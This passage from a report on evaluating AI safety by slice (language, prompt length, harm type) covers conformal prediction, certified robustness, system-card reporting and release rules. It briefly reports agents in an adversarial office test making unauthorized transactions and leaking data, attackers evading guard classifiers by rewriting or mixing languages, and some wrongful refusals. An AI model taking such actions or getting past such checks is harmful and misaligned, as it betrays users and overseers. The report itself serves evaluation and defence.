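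The overall threshold instead fails because forecasts for people with severe dementia have more large errors. A band wide enough for the average patient is too narrow for them, however much data the researchers collect.

The repair gives each group its own threshold but keeps it at or above the overall one. It also calibrates on forecasts from all the other rounds of cross-validation, which raises the typical number of visits per group and time point from about 17 to 78. For severe dementia, reaching 90% coverage required a band about twice as wide. The Gibbs method achieved almost the same coverage, but its bands were wider for rare, hard-to-predict groups.

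According to the paper's abstract, overall bands under-covered high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. That count seems to include failures by either standard method, because elsewhere the paper reports a rate of 44% for the overall threshold and 71% for separate ones. Single rows are also imprecise. The 82.5% for severe dementia comes from 40 visits, and its confidence interval is at least as wide as 68% to 91%. The average is firmer evidence. With the overall threshold, groups at high clinical risk fell an average of 6.1 percentage points short of the target (interval 3.3 to 8.9), while demographic groups met it on average.

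Some combinations of traits have too few calibration cases for a valid guarantee from their own data. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 cases, and patients with both the risk gene and severe dementia had about 12. Even the repaired bands covered these patients only about 91% of the time, against a 95% target.

### When equal coverage makes outcomes less equal

Wider bands and longer lists are less useful to the people who read them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested the consequences in preregistered trials with 600 paid participants, who guessed occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some worked alone, some saw prediction sets based on one overall threshold, and others saw sets based on a separate threshold for each group. The groups were defined by the age or gender of the person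 pictured, described or recorded.

The last column compares how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer for the most-helped and least-helped groups. A value of 1 means that all groups benefited equally:

| Task | Thresholds | Coverage gap | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Overall | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | By age | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
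| Biographies | Overall | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | By gender | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Recordings | Overall | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | By gender | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal but the benefits less equal. To raise coverage in a group where the model does poorly, the method has to add more answers to each set, and a long list gives a person little help. With separate thresholds, the sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people, though the drop could be due to chance.

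One reply is that large sets can accurately reflect a hard problem. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) points out that they may be unavoidable when an input remains ambiguous. Shortening older people's sets would make those sets look as helpful as everyone else's, but they would leave out the right answer more often.

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, doesn't fully accept this defence. It compared five conformal methods on four tasks, with AI models in place of the participants. Methods that narrowed the coverage gap tended to widen the gap in set sizes and made the benefits less equal. The best compromise set thresholds for clusters of answers, such as occupations that are about equally hard to recognize, rather than for groups of people. Liu and colleagues recommend prioritizing similar set sizes, but also measuring coverage and deciding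 in advance which standard cannot be compromised.

The results from the AI stand-ins support ranking methods, but not estimating the sizes of effects. In all three tasks run with both stand-ins and people, the two sets of results matched on which of two methods was less equal. But for voice recordings, the excess benefit to the favoured group was 79% with the stand-ins, compared with 28% in the human trial.

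The right standard depends on how the output is used. If a guard classifier blocks messages automatically, the relevant outcomes are the shares of harmful messages missed and harmless messages blocked in each slice. If a doctor or moderator makes the decision, equal coverage isn't enough, and evaluators also need to measure the accuracy of those decisions in each slice.

### Certificates for single inputs

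Certified robustness gives a narrower guarantee, made separately for each image, that a small change to the image won't change the classifier's prediction. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) describes the certificate as a radius around an image within which the prediction stays the same.

A common way to calculate the radius is randomized smoothing. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. The radius is

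R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and p_B is an upper limit on the share for any other answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this means every colour value can change by up to about 1% of its full range at once. Because the shares are estimated from random samples, the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty.

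The certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), an influential early paper on the method, gives this figure for a whole test set, so the published number is an average even though each certificate applies to a single image.

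Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, also report the worst class. These are their figures for existing models on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and Tiny-ImageNet with 200:

| Images | Radius | Certified accuracy, overall | Certified accuracy, worst class |
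|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.05 | 48.6% | 12% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.15 | 37.2% | 2% |

Each class had 50 test images, so a rate of 2% means one image, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. The worst class's observed rate also tends to be lower than its true rate, because the class was picked for having the lowest result (the winner's curse). If all ten CIFAR-10 classes had a true rate of 42.8%, the lowest observed rate would average about 32%. The observed 20% is far below that, so most of the gap between 20% and 42.8% is probably real.

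*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) had already found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where certified errors were high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships. The smoothing itself may be partly responsible, since *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows mathematically that it can create large gaps in accuracy between classes.

Jin and colleagues reduced the gap with extra training aimed at the worst class. At a radius of 0.25, accuracy on that class rose from 32% to 42% with no loss overall, but the difference is only five images. At a radius of 1.0, it rose from 2% to 4%, a difference of one image.

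Low certified accuracy in a class doesn't weaken the certificates its images do receive. A cat photograph and a ship photograph certified at the same radius have the same protection, but fewer cat photographs are both classified correctly and certified at that radius.

### When use differs from calibration

A change in the deployment mix can break a marginal guarantee. If the group with 72% coverage grows from 10% to 40% of cases, overall coverage falls from 90% to 84%. Separate thresholds for each group give a slice-conditional guarantee, which holds in any mix of the groups. The method of Gibbs and colleagues also protects against other changes in the mix that evaluators specify in advance.

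Neither approach protects against new content within a group. If Swahili speakers start using more slang, for example, the Swahili threshold may no longer be high enough. In one experiment in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90.0% under the calibration conditions to 73.9% after they changed. Attackers cause such changes deliberately, so a guard classifier calibrated on last month's harmful messages has no guarantee for messages rewritten to get past it.

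An image certificate is more durable because it depends only on the model and the image. However, it does not cover changes larger than its radius, and a small rotation or crop can easily exceed that radius when measured pixel by pixel. The published certified accuracy also stops applying when users send different kinds of images from those in the test set.

Evaluators can repair a conformal threshold by labelling a recent random sample from each slice and recalibrating. They also need to recalibrate whenever the developer updates the model, because the scores will change. For a slice with no calibration cases, such as the French prompts in the running example, the only prediction set with a guarantee is the one that contains every possible answer.

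## Reporting the results and deciding what to do

A safety report has to mention gaps such as the untested French prompts, because readers can't see them in the results. The template below lists the information an outsider needs to check a claim. The right-hand column gives the entries for the original 2,000-prompt test, using the earlier claim but with the limit relaxed from 2% to 3%.

| Item | Running example |
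|---|---|
| Claim | In the 1 March release, with all filters on, the assistant gives usable help with fraud, weapons or self-harm in at most 3% of its responses to adults who openly ask for it in a single message. The limit applies to each slice separately |
| Slices and reasons | English and Swahili, short and long (over 2,000 words). The evaluators fixed this list before testing, because most safety training uses short English prompts |
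| Source of prompts | The evaluators wrote them, so they are not a random sample of real requests |
| Excluded cases | None |
| Grader | A language model graded every response. On 70 extra long Swahili responses that native speakers labelled, it caught 14 of the 20 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 1 of the 50 safe ones. Nobody checked it in the other slices |
| Worst slice | Long Swahili prompts: 20% observed, or 26.5% after correcting for grader error (interval 10% to 50%) |
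| Averages | 1.7% on the test mix and 4.85% on the deployment mix (interval 3.1% to 6.6%) |
| Harmless requests refused | Not measured |
| Not tested | Disguised requests, longer conversations, and French, the language of 5% of users. Depending on the French results, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 4.6% to 9.6% |

The results for each slice follow, with 95% Wilson intervals:

| Slice | Cases | Failures | Failure rate | Interval |
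|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1,600 | 8 | 0.5% | 0.3% to 1.0% |
| English, long | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Swahili, short | 150 | 12 | 8% | 4.6% to 13.5% |
| Swahili, long | 50 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |

The row on excluded cases matters because excluding cases can remove failures from the results. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that identifies faces. If evaluators test it only on photographs in which another program has already found a face, they miss every failure to find one. For a chatbot, the report should include the number of prompts in each slice that timed out or triggered a provider's filter.

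### The Forum's advice and two system cards

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum advised developers not to combine results into a single score. It recommended reporting them by language (and dialect or script where relevant), type of harm, elicitation method (how testers try to obtain a harmful response) and disagreement between raters. The advice concerns tests on weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks, but the reasons for it apply to other harms too.

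The report on the running example only partly follows this advice. It separates the languages but pools fraud, weapons and self-harm, and it doesn't show how often the native speakers disagreed. Splitting the long Swahili prompts by type of harm would leave about 17 for each. Even if none of the 17 failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%, so the evaluators would need more prompts for the split to be useful.

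Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 112 combinations, but the results table gives a single rate for all of them. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses were harmless, so 5.33% failed. If every combination had the same number of prompts, one language could have a failure rate of up to 37%, or one policy area up to 85%, without changing the overall rate. On claude.ai, where 0.47% failed overall, those limits are 3.3% and 7.5%.

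In the card's text, Anthropic attributes most of the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 to illegal substances. If the policy areas are equally large, Fable 5.1 must have done at least 13 points worse than Opus 5 in that area. Anthropic also discussed illegal substances in its May card for Claude Opus 4.8, which improved by about 10 points in its predecessor's weakest area. In June, it named illegal substances as the main reason for Claude Sonnet 5's lower score. None of these three discussions of harmful requests includes the failure rate for illegal substances. The three cards also pool results across languages, whereas the April card for Mythos Preview had a figure for each language.

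Pooled scores are also hard to compare over time. With extended reasoning on, Mythos Preview's reported failure rate was 2.65% in April and 4.14% in Anthropic's June card. In between, Anthropic switched to a newer grader that caught more moderate violations, and it routinely updates its tests. Anyone who compared a new model's June score with Mythos Preview's April score would have mistaken these changes for a difference between models. Anthropic avoids this by publishing new scores for its older models each time.

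OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes more results by type of harm. In one test, agents worked in realistic office software, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions made mistakes likely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must ask for the user's approval. These are the shares of bad outcomes for GPT-6 Astra:

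| Outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (leaking private data) | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Service disruption | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Destructive action, weakened security or circumvented restriction | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the policy, Astra would narrowly meet an overall limit of 3%, but the rates for two outcomes exceed it. The table has no case counts, so a reader can't calculate intervals or tell whether 4.5% is reliably above 3%. It also doesn't split the results by language. OpenAI designed the test to be adversarial, so these rates don't estimate how often Astra leaks data in ordinary use.

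### What rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring results by slice. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider's instructions must, where appropriate, describe how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant for. The technical documentation for these systems must also give the accuracy for such groups alongside the overall accuracy.

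The Act sets no maximum failure rate for the worst group. Its wording covers groups of people, so Swahili speakers might count as a group but long prompts would not. These provisions don't apply to a general chatbot unless its provider intends it for a high-risk use.

The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

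In the United States, NIST's 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks covers how to analyze and report results, but it is voluntary. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognize the need for evaluations in under-represented languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

US export controls can make it harder to report results by language. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these controls can restrict who may read the prompts in a weapons or cyber test. A developer may therefore need legal clearance before native speakers in another country can check the translations.

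### Two release rules

Suppose the developer has to decide whether to release the assistant, with a limit of 3% in every slice. There are two natural rules:

- **Proof of harm:** block the release if the test shows that any slice exceeds 3%, meaning that its whole interval lies above 3%.
- **Proof of safety:** allow the release only if the test shows that every slice is below 3%, meaning that its whole interval lies below 3%.

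If we take the grader's labels as correct, short English prompts pass under both rules and both Swahili slices fail under both. The rules disagree about long English prompts, whose interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. These prompts pass under proof of harm because their true rate may well be below 3%, but fail under proof of safety because it may also be above 3%.

The main argument for proof of harm is that a good system doesn't fail just because there is little data. Suppose a slice has a true failure rate of 1% and the evaluators test 200 cases. Under proof of safety, the slice passes only if it has at most one failure, and the chance of that is about 40%. If long English prompts kept failing at a rate of 2%, they would need roughly 1,120 cases to pass.

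Requiring proof of safety gives the developer a reason to test more, whereas requiring proof of harm gives them a reason to test less. Under proof of harm, a slice that nobody tested, such as French, always passes. A slice with 2 failures in 20 cases also passes, because its interval starts at 2.8%, which is below the limit. A slice with a true failure rate of 10% therefore passes a 20-case test 68% of the time.

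The number of slices also affects the two rules differently. Under proof of harm, every extra slice adds another chance of a false alarm, so the evaluators should apply the Bonferroni correction. Both Swahili slices still exceed 3% after the correction. Proof of safety needs no correction to protect users. If one slice is truly above the limit, the developer can release the product only if that slice passes by mistake, and the chance of that is about 2.5% however many other slices there are.

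A sensible policy is to require proof of safety for every slice named in the claim, at least for severe harms. For slices that the evaluators only explored, the standard would be proof of harm. A result like the one for long English prompts should count as undecided, and the evaluators should test a larger sample whose size they fix in advance.

### Objections to judging by the worst slice

Any imperfect system fails on some slice if evaluators cut the data finely enough. In the running example, they could make a "slice" out of the 34 failed prompts and report a failure rate of 100%. The rule should therefore apply only to slices that evaluators described before seeing the results and that have a minimum number of cases. Barocas and colleagues similarly consider conclusive tests most feasible for a few important groups. But a developer could choose a coarse list of slices that hides a known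 weakness, so outside reviewers should be able to add slices before testing begins.

Another worry is that a tiny slice can block a release that would benefit everyone else. If the rule requires proof of safety, a slice with fewer than 125 cases can't pass even with no failures. Often the only problem is too little testing, as with long Swahili prompts, and the evaluators can collect more cases.

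The objection is stronger when a slice is rare in real use. If 0.1% of users write in some language and 20% of their prompts fail, the slice adds only 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If accidental harm were the only concern, the developer could reasonably release the product without supporting that language. But rarity doesn't prevent misuse, because an attacker can choose to write in that language.

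Failure rates also don't measure severity. In one test conversation, Fable 5.1 refused to name a drug dose for injection but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly and counted many such responses as failures even though they discouraged drug use. A 4% rate of such failures may be less worrying than a 0.5% rate of usable help with weapons. This is a good reason to set stricter limits for worse harms, but not to return to a single average, which doesn't measure severity either. Stricter limits require larger tests to confirm.

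The same response can also be more dangerous in one slice than in another. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an answer about biological materials may pose little risk in most countries but give real help to an attacker in a country with weak controls on access to those materials. Evaluators may therefore need different limits for the same harm in different countries.

Finally, publishing the weak slices could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that test items can contain dangerous details, and that each added language creates more ways these can leak, such as through translators, translation services and annotation platforms. It recommends being open about methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive items private.

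Publishing failure rates by slice shows attackers which language to try, even though the rates contain no test items. A determined attacker can find this out anyway by repeating requests in several languages. Ordinary users have less reason to test this, so they lose more from secrecy. The case for withholding a result is strongest when the harm is severe and the developer hasn't fixed the weakness. Even then, the public report should state that a result is missing and when it will appear, and outside evaluators should see the result in the meantime.

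### Repairs and their costs

Giving the model better instructions is probably the easiest fix. Anthropic reports that the claude.ai system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate on single harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, while wrongful refusals rose from zero to 0.34%. However, a system prompt protects only the product that uses it.

A repair can also reduce one harm without reducing another. The confirmation policy cut unauthorized transactions by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%, but it didn't reduce data leaks by Astra. Evaluators should therefore retest every slice after a repair.

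Adding training data for a weak slice can create new errors if the data are unbalanced. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes this in a guard classifier that screens prompts. The classifier missed far more harmful prompts in other languages than in English, so the developers translated the harmful training examples but not the harmless ones. The classifier then learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe.

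The developers fixed this by translating each harmful prompt, and a harmless one on the same topic, into 46 languages. But the added translations caused the classifier to catch fewer harmful prompts in English at one point, when harmless translations made up 65.6% of the training data. The developers then limited the number of translations and protected the English examples.

Quality control was hardest in languages with little training data. In a small trial with Amharic, an automated check rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that manual review found accurate. The developers switched that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the translation models typically refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language, and more in low-resource languages.

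Worst-group training changes the goal of training instead of the data. It minimizes the highest loss in any listed group rather than the average loss:

minimize over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. One common version multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × L_g) after every step, where η controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two equally weighted groups have losses of 0.1 and 0.5 and η is 1, their weights become 0.40 and 0.60, so the worse group's loss counts more in the next step. This method requires group labels for the training data. It may also lower average performance, and the model may memorize the examples in a very small group.

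Setting a separate threshold for each slice is quicker because it requires no retraining. HaloGuard has one for each type of harm, so that the classifier catches more prompts in high-risk categories and raises fewer false alarms in mostly legitimate ones. The same approach works for languages, but a lower threshold also blocks more harmless responses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 Swahili responses are unsafe and the classifier catches 20 of them. Lowering the threshold might catch 80, but block 700 harmless responses instead of 50. The product must also recognize the language correctly, and attackers may mix languages to get the most lenient threshold.

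Long inputs need a different fix if the classifier can read only part of them. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes dividing the text into overlapping windows, checking each one and flagging the whole input if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, a 10,000-token input takes about four checks instead of one. The extra checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each window has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, four windows have a 3.9% chance of at least one.

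The developer can also support fewer uses. If the assistant in the running example rejected long Swahili prompts, its overall failure rate would fall from 4.85% to 3.2%, but short Swahili prompts would still fail too often. Rejecting all Swahili prompts would lower the rate to 0.75%, but it would also block 40% of current use. The product has to enforce the restriction, because a notice that Swahili is unsupported won't stop anyone from writing prompts in Swahili.

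After release, the developer should keep measuring each slice on a random sample of real prompts. Suppose repairs bring the failure rate for long Swahili prompts down to 2%, and people label 300 responses from that slice every month. They should find about six failures a month. If the true rate stays at 2%, they would find 12 or more in only about 2% of months, so the developer could set an alarm at 12. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would go off in about half of all months. Doing this for four slices takes 14,400 labels a year, and the alarm goes off only after failures have reached users.
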